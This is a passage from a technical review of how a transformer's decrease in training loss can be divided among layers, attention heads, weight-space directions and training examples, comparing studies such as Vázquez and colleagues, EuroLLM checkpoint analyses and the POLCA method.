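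- In translation, a decoder predicts each token of the translation from the source sentence and the translation so far.

All the models had 12 layers, split into six encoder and six decoder layers for translation. The main experiments used 1.9 million sentence pairs in English and German from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The feed-forward matrices had shares an order of magnitude larger than the attention matrices under all three objectives, but the distribution over layers differed:

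| Model | Attention matrices | Feed-forward matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Largest in the last layers, moderate in the first two, small in the middle | Large in the first layer, with a steep rise toward the last |
| Causal | Largest in layer 1 and layers 6–10, lower in the last | Rising with every layer |
| Translation encoder | Query and key largest in the first layer; value and output largest in the first and last | Rising steadily |
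| Translation decoder | Similar to the causal model, but value and output stay high in the last layer | Moderate at first, then rising steeply |

Vázquez and colleagues attribute these profiles to what each objective requires. For example, a masked model has to identify the missing tokens in its last layers, while a causal model sees only the preceding text and may rely more on its middle layers. These explanations agree with earlier studies of what the layers represent, but Vázquez and colleagues did not test them directly.

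Vázquez and colleagues tested whether the profiles depend on the data by training more models on English, German, Finnish and Estonian, with 700,000 to 5 million sentences from two collections. The profiles changed little. The main exception was the masked model for Estonian, the language with the least data, whose first layers accounted for a larger share of the total. They conclude that the architecture and the objective mainly determine the profile. But they used the same optimizer settings throughout, so their results do not show whether different settings would change the profile.

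#### Which layers settled first

The shares were largest early in training and then fell quickly. Vázquez and colleagues smoothed them with a 1,000-step moving average, which removes any single-step peaks. They found that earlier layers tended to settle before later ones. In the causal and translation models, the feed-forward matrices settled much later than the attention matrices, especially in layers 10 to 12.

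By contrast, the masked model's middle layers were nearly inactive throughout training, and their attention matrices settled especially early. The embeddings, the first layer and layers 10 to 12 contributed heavily at the start, and their shares fluctuated for much longer than in the other models.

The learning rate rose for 8,000 steps and then declined on a schedule of 125,000 steps, and this decline also makes all the shares smaller. If the decline was linear, the rate was still 56 percent of its maximum at step 60,000, so the decline can explain only part of the drop in the shares. It also cannot explain why some layers settled before others, because all layers had the same schedule.

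#### Positive shares

Vázquez and colleagues counted how often each type of matrix had a positive share in a single step.

| | Causal | Masked | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Key | 29 | 1,565 | 64 |
| Query | 24 | 2,055 | 64 |
| Value | 24 | 24 | 130 |
| Attention output | 24 | 6 | 113 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 24 | 0 | 59 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 24 | 0 | 131 |
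| Last step with a positive share | 1,072 | 59,727 | 2,673 |

In the causal and translation models, positive shares occurred only in the first 3 percent of training. In the masked model they continued almost to the end, nearly all of them in the attention matrices of layers 2 to 5. They were rare even in the masked model, where the query matrices raised the loss in about 0.3 percent of 720,000 cases (12 layers times about 60,000 steps).

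Vázquez and colleagues interpret the late positive shares as a sign that masked language modeling is a noisier optimization process. A simpler possible explanation is that the masked model's middle layers had very small shares. A share close to zero changes sign easily, so the same amount of noise would produce more positive shares in those layers than elsewhere.

No layer or sub-layer had a positive total over a whole run, unlike the first and last layers of ResNet-20. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the task, architecture or network size might explain the difference. The way they estimated the shares might also explain it. Their first-order formula misses the effect of curvature, and they do not specify which data they used for the gradient. Each model trained for 48 hours on a single GPU, which is far too little time to compute a gradient over all the data at every update. If they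 used the same batch that produced the update, the estimate would be biased toward negative shares, as described earlier for synaptic intelligence. Their results are therefore weak evidence that transformers have no hurting layers.

#### The size of the totals

The totals for single components run into the millions, and in some of the additional experiments into the tens of millions. These are too large to be average nats per token, and the training settings in the appendix do not resolve the question of units. The settings suggest that each update combined 16 batches of up to 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 in all. If Vázquez and colleagues summed the loss over these tokens instead of averaging it, it would start at about 341,000 nats. All the components together could lower it by at most that amount, yet single components have totals many times larger.

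Summing over tokens therefore does not fully explain the totals. First-order errors, which were large in the 2019 experiments, could account for the rest. So could the 16-bit arithmetic, because programs that train in 16-bit usually multiply the loss by a large constant to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. A constant factor would not affect the layer profiles, but first-order errors could, because they are larger in layers with higher curvature.

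### A model with 1.7 billion parameters

Eichin and colleagues studied a much larger model, EuroLLM-1.7B, which its developers trained on 4 trillion tokens in many languages. A later section explains the theory behind their scores. For layers, the scores work in the same way as shares. They did not have the original training run, only 37 checkpoints from its first phase, so they simulated one training update at each:

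1. Load the checkpoint and draw a new batch with the same mix of data as in the original training, 3,072 sequences of 4,096 tokens in 35 languages.
2. Perform one AdamW update with this batch.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on a second, unseen batch at 100 points along the update.
4. Average these gradients, multiply them by the parameter movements, and add up the results for each layer and type of parameter.

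The analysis took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one GPU. The loss on the new batch fell by an average of 0.000605 nats per update, and the scores reproduced this change with an average error of less than 0.01 percent. Measuring the loss on a different batch from the one used for the update avoids the bias from reusing a mini-batch.

Early in training, most of the decrease in loss came from the feed-forward blocks, first those near the input and then those near the output. Around step 60,000 this trend reversed. The middle and lower layers became relatively more important, and the attention matrices began to contribute. The embeddings contributed little. Eichin and colleagues hypothesize that the model first builds representations and later learns to combine information from the context.

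The effect of weight decay changed at about the same time. It grew sharply until around step 50,000 and more slowly afterward. In the output matrix, weight decay lowered the loss before step 60,000 and raised it afterward.

#### What one simulated update can reveal

Simulating an update at a checkpoint shows which layers would lower the loss if training continued for one more step. Eichin and colleagues found that the layers' scores changed smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, which suggests that the scores reflect the state of the model and not just the choice of batch. The method is therefore suitable for detecting slow changes in each layer's share of the loss decrease.

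The scores cannot show what happened between checkpoints. Each training step used 12.6 million tokens, so training on 4 trillion tokens took about 318,000 steps, and the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart on average. A layer could learn something important in 1,000 steps and leave no trace in the scores. The shift near step 60,000 might have been gradual or made up of several shorter changes.

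Multiplying the loss change from one simulated update by the number of steps between checkpoints also does not give the total change between them. If every update lowered the loss by 0.000605 nats, the loss would fall by about 190 nats over the whole run, but even a model that guessed uniformly among a million tokens would start at only 13.8 nats. The estimate is too large partly because 0.000605 includes only the effect of the new batch. Momentum and weight decay, whose effects Eichin and colleagues calculated separately, can raise the loss.

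They found that the effect of momentum alternated in sign, and connect this to oscillations other researchers have observed in training. But with thousands of updates between measurements, a regular oscillation looks much like a random sequence of signs, so the scores do not show how fast the effect oscillates or whether it is regular.

Eichin and colleagues used a small network that classifies digits to test how many steps one can leave out. They kept the steps with the largest changes in loss and tried to reconstruct the final network's predictions from those steps' scores alone. This worked well with 60 percent of the steps, a far larger fraction than 37 out of 318,000. They point out that scores for single steps remain valid even when they don't add up to the whole run.

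#### Comparison with the smaller models

EuroLLM's lower layers became more important later in training, which seems to contradict the pattern in which lower layers settle first, but the two studies barely overlap in the amount of training they cover. Vázquez and colleagues recorded 60,000 updates of 32,768 tokens each, or about 2 billion tokens, as many as EuroLLM processed in its first 160 updates. The shift in EuroLLM came after about 750 billion tokens. Lower layers might settle first early in training and become relatively more important again much later. No study has measured both periods in the same model, and the models also differ in size and architecture.

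### Layer size and learning rate

A layer can have a large share simply because it has many parameters. Lan and colleagues noted that the shares in their two MNIST networks were somewhat correlated with layer size. In the fully connected network, the first layer has 78,500 of the 84,060 parameters.

The optimizer affects how much a layer's share of the loss change depends on its size. Adam moves most parameters by similar distances, so if the movements are downhill, a layer's first-order share is roughly minus the learning rate times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient entries. Doubling the number of parameters with typical gradients then doubles the share. Under plain SGD, the share depends on the sum of the squared entries, so a few parameters with large gradients can outweigh many others.

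Feed-forward matrices dominate partly because they are larger. In the models that Vázquez and colleagues trained, each feed-forward matrix has 2,048 × 512 parameters and each attention matrix has 512 × 512, a ratio of four to one. If a feed-forward matrix has ten times the share of an attention matrix, its share per parameter is still 2.5 times as large. Vázquez and colleagues instead attribute the dominance to feed-forward blocks receiving updates from every token, while attention updates depend on which tokens the model attends to. This is less convincing because attention matrices also process every token. Size cannot explain differences between layers of the same design, such as the rise in feed-forward shares toward the last layer.

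A layer's total allocation is its part of the decrease in loss, and the average per parameter shows how much a typical parameter contributed. Neither is the correct measure in every case, so a comparison between groups of different sizes should give both.

The learning rate has a more direct effect. In plain gradient descent, a layer with ten times the learning rate but the same gradient has ten times the first-order share in a single step. With curvature, the learning rate can also change the sign of a share, as in the earlier two-parameter example, where $x$ helped at a learning rate of 0.15 and hurt at 0.21.

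### Update size

Even with a single learning rate, the optimizer may change some layers much more than others relative to the size of their weights. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested how much this matters when a trained model learns a new objective. He compared the model's internal vectors before and after training at seven depths, after rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible, and fitted a line to the amount of change by depth. This measures how much the vectors changed, not each layer's share of the loss decrease. In ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs, meaning that the vectors changed more at depths closer to the output.

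Billa then rescaled every layer's update after each step to 0.001 times the length of the layer's weights, keeping its direction the same. If later layers change more only because they receive larger updates, the slope should disappear. The table gives the results for five models that continued with their original type of training objective.

| Model | Arrangement of attention and feed-forward blocks | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equalized updates |
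|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |

In the sequential models, the feed-forward block receives the output of the attention block, while in the parallel models both blocks receive the same input. Unequal updates explain the entire slope in Pythia-160M, part of it in CodeGen and little or none of it in the other three. The difference between the two designs did not persist in larger models, where the slope with equalized updates was 0.099 for OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B. Changing the objective to SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence, removed the positive slope in all four models other than BERT.

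These results do not carry over directly to loss change allocation. The vectors at a given depth reflect changes in all the layers below, so they may change more closer to the output even if every layer changes by the same amount. Shares do not have this problem because they belong to particular parameters. Billa's experiments also involved training finished models further, whereas the studies of shares followed models from the start of training.

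His control could still be applied to shares, to show whether the upper feed-forward matrices keep their large shares when all layers receive updates of the same relative size. It would not remove every effect of scale, because a layer with larger weights would still move farther in absolute terms. Rescaling the updates also changes the training run, so the resulting shares would describe a different run rather than correct those of the original.

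### Slowing down one part of the network

The timing of learning also depends on the learning rate of a single component. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer language model with 270 million parameters. Early in training, they reduced the learning rate of the query and key matrices in the upper half of the model to a quarter of its normal value, leaving the learning rate of all other parameters unchanged.

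In the ordinary run, the upper attention heads were concentrating on a few positions after 3 percent of training. In the modified run, with the lower learning rate, this happened only after 20 percent. In both runs, the lower layers learned to attend to earlier occurrences of the same token at the same point in training. To measure how much the model relied on the upper attention, the researchers set its query and key matrices to zero. After 3 percent of training, this raised the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 82.3 in the ordinary run and by 0.35 in the modified run.

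The modified model also reached a lower final loss than the ordinary model (3.270 versus 3.288 nats, averaged over three runs), and it needed 13 percent fewer tokens to match the ordinary model's final loss. Halving the learning rate for the whole network instead made the final result much worse. The explanation in *Learning Less Is More* is that the upper heads normally settle into attention patterns before the lower layers have developed stable features for them to use.

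This experiment did not measure shares, but it affects how to interpret them. The architecture and the objective do not alone determine when a layer learns, since temporarily changing one learning rate delayed the specialization of the upper layers by a large part of the run. Early learning in a component is also not necessarily good for the final model. The upper attention matrices may well have had negative shares early in the ordinary run, as the model came to depend on them, but slowing their learning improved the result.

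The effect depends on the design of the feed-forward block. Slowing the upper attention matrices lowered the final perplexity by 0.50 in the original design, but by only 0.02 in a Llama-like design, where the block multiplies two signals together. EuroLLM is based on the Llama architecture, while the models trained by Vázquez and colleagues lacked this multiplication. This difference may also help explain why attention learned at different times in the two studies.

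### Why attention can lag behind the output layer

In some cases one component has to learn before another can. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied this in a very small transformer that learns whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. The model has one attention head and a linear output layer. Its prediction is

$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$$

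where $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the output weight of that symbol. The attention comes from a score $\alpha_i$ for each symbol. Differentiating the prediction with respect to one of these scores gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_j} = \gamma_j\left(\beta_j - \sum_i \beta_i\gamma_i\right)$$

If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero, because the attention on all the symbols adds up to one. Moving attention from one symbol to another then doesn't change the prediction, so the attention scores have no gradient and their first-order shares are zero. Once the output layer gives the target symbol a different weight from the others, attention to that symbol starts to affect the prediction.

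Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that, with suitable step sizes, a model can learn the task by updating the output layer once, then the attention scores once, and then training the output layer further. If training starts from uniform attention and updates the attention scores first, then trains only the output layer, it fails for at least one choice of target symbol. When they trained both parts together with 50 symbols, the output weights separated first. The attention began to move noticeably at step 31 and was nearly complete at step 127.

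Loss change allocation would show the output layer learning first and the attention later. As with the earlier two-factor loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, it would not show that the output layer's learning made the attention's learning possible.

The same order appeared in most of the other tasks Han and Ghoshdastidar tried, including a simplified form of the task that induction heads perform. In one task the output layer led only very briefly. In another, where the sequence had to contain both of two symbols, training only the attention gave 94 percent accuracy, compared with 93 percent from the three-stage procedure. That model had four heads and random output weights, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads may have had useful output weights from the start. A large language model also starts with random weights and has many more heads, so its attention might not need the output layer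 to learn first. The late rise of attention in EuroLLM, after hundreds of billions of tokens, probably needs another explanation.

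## Dividing the loss change among attention heads

Researchers usually describe a transformer's circuits in terms of attention heads, so layers and weight matrices are coarse units for dividing its loss change. A head's share of the loss change is the sum of the shares of its parameters, which are slices of the layer's query, key, value and output matrices. Only one study seems to have published shares for individual heads, so most evidence on how heads develop comes from other measurements.

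### Slicing the matrices by head

Programs often store each of these four matrices for all of a layer's heads together, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that splitting them by head is easy. If a row vector multiplies the matrix from the left, each head has its own block of columns in the query, key and value matrices and its own block of rows in the output matrix. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) cuts up the output matrix in this way to separate what each head adds to the residual stream:

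$$\text{attention output} = \sum_h Z_h W_O^{(h)}$$

Here $Z_h$ is the head's weighted average of the value vectors, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is its block of the output matrix. In the models that Vázquez and colleagues trained, vectors have 512 numbers and each of the eight heads works with 64. Each slice therefore has 512 × 64 = 32,768 parameters, and each head's four slices have 131,072 in total.

A program that already computes every parameter's share needs no extra gradients for this. It adds up the shares within each slice and then adds the four slices:

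$$A_h = A_{Q,h} + A_{K,h} + A_{V,h} + A_{O,h}$$

Because of the rescaling problem described earlier, the query and key terms are meaningful only as a sum, and so are the value and output terms.

### Shared key and value matrices

In grouped-query attention, changing a key or value matrix affects every head that shares it. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), for example, tests one query head in such a model and notes that other heads in its key–value group also changed.

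The chain rule gives a way to split the matrix's share among these heads. Suppose that each head in the group has its own copy $W^{(h)}$ of the shared matrix $W$, and that all the copies have the same values. The gradient for $W$ is then the sum of the gradients for the copies:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{h} \frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{(h)}}$$

All the copies make the same movement $\Delta_W$. Multiplying by this movement entry by entry, adding up the entries and integrating along the step gives each head's part of the share:

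$$A_W^{(h)} = \Delta_W \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{(h)}}(\theta_t + s\Delta)\, ds$$

These parts sum exactly to the loss change allocated to the shared matrix. For example, suppose a key weight increases by 0.01, and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −3 through head A and +2 through head B. Ignoring curvature, the weight's share is −0.01, of which head A gets −0.03 and head B gets +0.02. Dividing the share equally would give each head −0.005 and hide that the weight's increase raised the loss through head B.

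Automatic differentiation normally returns only the summed gradient, so the program has to create the copies explicitly and keep their gradients separate. The split also solves the rescaling problem for single heads, because if a step only rescales the shared key matrix and compensates in the group's query matrices, each head's query share cancels its part of the key share.

### Parameters that belong to no single head

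Feed-forward blocks are separate from the heads, and any bias that a layer adds after combining its heads belongs to none of them. The normalization step before an attention block scales the input to all the heads in that layer, and one could divide its share of the loss change among them by the same chain rule. This does not work for the embeddings, because every head in the network depends on them and their effect on the loss can pass through several heads in successive layers.

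The heads' shares therefore do not add up to the change in loss, so a per-head analysis should report the remainder. The remainder can be most of the total, since the feed-forward matrices' shares were about ten times as large as those of the attention matrices in the models of Vázquez and colleagues.

A head may also be the wrong unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* breaks weight matrices into learned components, and none of the components in the attention layers lies entirely within one head. The paper treats this as weak evidence that computations are spread across heads. If they are, a head's share of the loss change combines parts of several computations.

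### The head heatmaps

Vázquez and colleagues made heatmaps of the shares of individual heads in their masked, causal and translation models, summed over all of training. Each model has 12 layers of eight heads, and the heatmaps show the key, query and value slices separately, which makes 288 values per model. Within most layers, the heads differ very little. The exceptions Vázquez and colleagues name are layers 1, 9 and 12 of the masked model, layers 3 and 7 of the causal model, and layers 5 and 7 of the translation model.

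They connect the differences in these layers to specialization, where particular heads perform particular functions. They see the similarity elsewhere as support for earlier findings that many heads are redundant and can be removed without much harm.

Similar totals are weak evidence of redundancy, because two heads can lower the loss by the same amount while doing different things. Adam also makes similar totals likely, because under Adam, slices of equal size have similar first-order shares if their gradients are similar in size. Vázquez and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training, makes heads redundant. This cannot explain the similarity in their own models, which they trained without attention dropout.

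The heatmaps leave out the output matrix, so they do not show any head's full share. Rescaling between the value and output matrices could also affect the value slices, and nothing in the heatmaps would cancel that effect.

### What totals over training can hide

A head may specialize briefly with little effect on its total. Suppose one head lowers the loss by 1 unit in each 1,000-step period for 60,000 steps, and a second does the same except in one period, when it lowers the loss by 6 units. Their totals are still close, at −60 and −65. Two heads that learn at completely different times can also have identical totals.

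Normalizing over the entire heatmap makes such differences harder to see, because large differences between layers take up most of the color range. Vázquez and colleagues normalized their values this way, and their color scale runs from about −3 to 1, which suggests the units are standard deviations from the mean. If totals across the map have a standard deviation of 50 units, the two heads in the example differ by only 0.1 on this scale. If the values are deviations from the mean, a head with a positive value may still have lowered the loss, but by less than average.

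The totals also mostly describe early training, because the shares were largest then and fell quickly. Recording each head's share at every step would avoid these problems and take only about 23 MB for 96 heads and 60,000 steps, at four bytes per number.

Other research confirms that heads can change roles. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia language models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". They intervened on individual heads to find those that carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of this information early in training. By step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end. The model had already reached 99.0 percent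 accuracy by step 2,000 and finished at 94.8 percent. In all ten runs of a smaller Pythia model, the three leading heads also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

Even a step-by-step record of shares might not show such a change. Shares divide changes in loss, so if one head takes over from another while the loss on these sentences stays level, the heads' shares may be close to zero or cancel out.

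### Shares, ablation and redundancy

Researchers ask at least three different questions about a head, and a head can rank high on one and low on another.

| Question | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the head's movement lower the loss? | Share of the loss change | Follows the head's weights along the actual training steps |
| How much worse is the trained model without it? | Ablation | Replaces the head's output and measures the damage |
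| How complex is its learned function? | Refined local learning coefficient | Varies the head's weights around their trained values |

Shares and ablation give different results when heads depend on or duplicate each other. The table compares the earlier two-factor loss with one where either factor alone is enough to lower the loss. Here $a$ and $b$ stand for two heads that move together from 0 to 1, and ablation sets a head back to 0.

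| Loss | Share of each head | Increase in loss without one head | Increase without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½(1 − ab)², both heads needed | −¼ | ½ | ½ |
| ½(1 − a)²(1 − b)², either head is enough | −¼ | 0 | ½ |

The shares are the same in both cases, but removing one head undoes all of the learning in the first case and none in the second.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found a related disagreement between gradients and ablation. Ye trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to reverse or sort short sequences of numbers, then tested them on longer sequences. For each head and feed-forward block, Ye measured the size of the loss gradient and the drop in accuracy when the component's output was replaced with its average. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and it was −0.18 in one sorting run.

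Redundancy explains part of the gap. In the sorting models, some heads had large gradients but mattered little individually. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares the effect of removing several heads with the average effect of removing one. Ye counted 35 such heads in ten runs, or 3.5 per run. If the joint test removed all of those in a run, the individual effects would add up to a drop of about 11 points, and the real drop was about four times as large.

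Ye's study measures the size of the gradient in a trained model. This size has no sign and does not include the parameters' movement, so the scores do not divide a loss change, and the study does not test loss change allocation directly. But the either-head example shows that shares of the loss change can also give credit to heads that the trained model could individually do without.

### Measuring a head's complexity

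Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measure complexity by how precisely training has to set a head's weights. They hold the rest of the network fixed and consider all settings of the head's weights near the trained ones that change the loss by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of these settings, the coefficient is

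$$\lambda = -\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

Halving a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ divides the volume of allowed weights by about $2^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For a single weight $v$ with the loss $v^2$, the allowed range is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the coefficient is ½. It is ¼ for the flatter loss $v^4$ and 0 for a weight that does not affect the loss. A high coefficient means that many of the head's weights must be set precisely.

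By this definition, the losses $v^2$ and $100v^2$ both have a coefficient of ½. But if training moves $v$ from 1 to 0, $v$'s share of the loss change is −1 in the first case and −100 in the second, so complexity does not determine contribution to the loss decrease.

The volume is too hard to compute for a real head, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. They change the head's weights at random, while pulling them toward low loss and toward their trained values, and then multiply the average increase in loss by a constant (30 in their experiments). The pull toward the trained values makes the estimate depend on steepness after all. With their formula and settings, the estimate is about 0.12 for $v^2$ and 0.48 for $100v^2$. This may help explain why ranking the heads by their final estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the sum of each head's curvatures.

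Wang and colleagues applied the method to a language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks. The heads' coefficients started out similar and diverged during training, and heads with the same function followed similar curves. In the second layer, heads that memorize common combinations of tokens ended with higher coefficients than induction heads and bracket-matching heads, which follow simpler rules.

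Researchers can also compute the coefficient on a different dataset from the one used in training. The two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues found more punctuation and special characters in the predictions that depended most on this head than in those that depended most on the other.

At the end of training, the coefficients ranked the heads in nearly the same order as an ablation that replaces a head's output with its output on another text. The two methods differed more during training. For example, one first-layer head that eventually became a memorizing head looked unusual under ablation for much of the run, but its coefficient followed a curve similar to those of the other memorizing heads.

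Wang and colleagues warn that the estimate assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. They also have no true values to compare it with, and trust its ranking of the heads more than the exact numbers. Their model has only about 3 million parameters, so computing shares, ablation effects and coefficients for the same run should be feasible, though no published study seems to have done this.

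### Related measures

Other methods connect heads to the loss without dividing its change among them. Olsson and colleagues recorded how the loss on 10,000 tokens changed while induction heads formed, and compared this with the effect of removing each head. Removing an induction head tended to reverse the change. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) scores heads after each pass through the training data by multiplying their outputs by the gradient and taking the absolute value. These scores do not show whether a head helps or hurts, and they do not sum to the loss change.

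The closest recent work is *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads* by Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026). They show that when gradient descent with infinitely small steps updates only some of the heads, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of those heads' gradient. Apart from the sign, this rate is the heads' first-order share per unit of training time. They used the length of each head's gradient to choose which heads to train when fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning.

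In every comparison, training the half of the heads with the largest gradients gave better average results than training the other half. For example, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on math problems rose from 26.6 percent before fine-tuning to 36.7 percent after training the top half and 30.9 percent after training the bottom half. Training a random half did even better on this test, at 38.6 percent, but the top half beat a random half in 9 of 12 comparisons. These results suggest that a score related to shares can help predict which heads are worth training, but they do not measure how much each head lowered the loss during training.

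Eichin and colleagues divided the loss changes of a large language model, but reported them by layer and parameter type, not by head. The only direct evidence on heads therefore seems to be the 2022 heatmaps. These cover one model for each of three objectives, use first-order estimates, leave out the output matrices and do not show how the shares changed over time.

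## Dividing the loss change by direction in weight space and by training example

A network can learn a new skill through changes spread over many weights, heads and layers, and these changes can lower the loss on some examples while raising it on others. Two methods take this into account when dividing the loss change. Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), by Kangaslahti and colleagues, divides it by direction in weight space and by individual example. ExPLAIND, by Eichin and colleagues, still divides it among parameters, but traces each parameter's movement to the training examples and weight decay that caused it.

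### Directions instead of weights

A direction is a list with one number per parameter, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Moving along it changes the parameters together in fixed proportions. A single weight is the special case where one entry is 1 and the others are 0. A direction's first-order share of the loss change is the slope of the loss along it times the movement along it.

Suppose a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and that increasing both together lowers the loss while moving them apart raises it. The table divides the loss change from one step in two ways.

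| Unit | Slope | Movement | First-order share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y together, (1, 1)/√2 | −1 | 0.100 | −0.10 |
| x against y, (1, −1)/√2 | 2 | 0.040 | +0.08 |
| x alone | 0.707 | 0.099 | +0.07 |
| y alone | −2.121 | 0.042 | −0.09 |

Each pair adds up to −0.02 because rotating the coordinates does not change the dot product of gradient and movement. Going by the weights' shares, $x$ appears to hurt and $y$ to help, but the useful movement involves both equally.

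The choice of directions can also remove the ambiguity about how to divide interactions. If the loss is quadratic and the directions are eigenvectors of its Hessian, moving along one direction does not change the slope along the others. There are then no interactions to divide, and each direction's share is the same for every path between the same endpoints.

Experiments on small networks suggest that different skills can share weights. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks with two hidden layers on two unrelated groups of tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one group's main task recoverable. After brief retraining, the pruned networks often recovered some performance on the other group's task too, so the two skills shared neurons. The overlap varied widely with the random seed, and in some networks the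 two tasks used separate neurons.

Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers on three modular arithmetic tasks at once and looked for the directions along which the weights varied most during training. Keeping two to six of these directions recovered 95 percent of the final accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the straight line from the initial to the final weights is a single direction that reproduces the trained network exactly. A more informative result is that simplifying each matrix separately worked badly. Keeping the 64 largest components of each matrix's change gave accuracies between 3 and 87 percent, depending on the model and the weight decay.

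Xu also found that directions of large movement need not correspond to skills. Removing any one of the first three such directions destroyed performance on all three tasks. Removing ten directions chosen from the gradients of the addition task lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points but changed accuracy on the other two by at most 1 point, so the effect depends on how the directions are chosen.

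### Examples with opposite loss changes

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, give a reason to keep examples separate. They trained an image classifier with full-batch gradient descent, recorded the loss on every training image, and picked out the images whose loss rose or fell most in a single step. These images often formed recognizable pairs of groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. One step would raise the probability of "plane" for every image with sky, which lowered the loss on the planes and raised it on the other objects. The next step did the reverse.

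The swings grew for some time before they showed in the average loss, because the groups were small. Rosenfeld and Risteski found similar pairs of groups in text, such as passages where a colon precedes "the" and passages where it precedes a new line. They sorted the examples by eye, so the evidence shows that such groups exist, but not how much of the data belongs to them.

Averaging also hides when the network learns each task. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 tasks, some of which came up more often than others. In each task, the network had to determine whether exactly one of two particular input bits was 1. The loss on each task fell sharply at its own time, but the fall in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task.

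A single task can combine several skills. In a second experiment, each task required one computation of its own and one that it shared with other tasks. The loss on one of these tasks fell to a plateau when the network learned one computation, then fell again when it learned the other. Clustering examples by their loss curves would give this task a separate curve, even though it belongs with different tasks at different times. POLCA addresses this by giving each example a separate curve for every direction.

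### How POLCA works

#### Choosing the directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few steepest directions of the loss, about as many as there are classes in the data. This is why Kangaslahti and colleagues build their directions from the Hessian. At each of a series of checkpoints, the program takes the steepest direction that is perpendicular to all those it has already chosen. If the columns of $B$ are the directions so far, the new one is the top eigenvector of

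$$(I - BB^\top)\,H(\theta_t)$$

The factor in brackets removes any component along the earlier directions. The program never builds the Hessian, because finding the top eigenvector only requires multiplying the Hessian by vectors.

#### Calculating the shares

For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, let $\Delta$ be the movement between two checkpoints and $g_x$ the gradient of the loss on that example. The share is

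$$A_t(x,b) = \langle b, g_x(\theta_t)\rangle\langle b, \Delta\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_t(x,b)\,\langle b, \Delta\rangle^2$$

The angle brackets are dot products. The first term is the first-order estimate, and the second term corrects it for $\lambda_t(x,b)$, the curvature of the example's loss along $b$. Kangaslahti and colleagues include this correction because they selected directions for high curvature.

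Computing this curvature separately for thousands of examples would take too long, so they scale the curvature of the average loss by how much the example's slope changed compared with the average slope:

$$\lambda_t(x,b) \approx \lambda_t(X,b)\,\frac{\langle b,\, g_x(\theta_{t+1}) - g_x(\theta_t)\rangle}{\langle b,\, g_X(\theta_{t+1}) - g_X(\theta_t)\rangle}$$

Here $X$ is the whole dataset. If $b$ is an eigenvector of the current Hessian, the denominator is approximately $\lambda_t(X,b)\langle b,\Delta\rangle$, and the share simplifies to

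$$A_t(x,b) \approx \langle b, \Delta\rangle \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\langle b, g_x(\theta_t)\rangle + \langle b, g_x(\theta_{t+1})\rangle\right]$$

This is the trapezoid rule, one of the integration rules that Lan and colleagues compared with Simpson's. The simplification is derived rather than taken from a published result. It suggests that a program could average the slopes at the two checkpoints and skip the curvature estimate.

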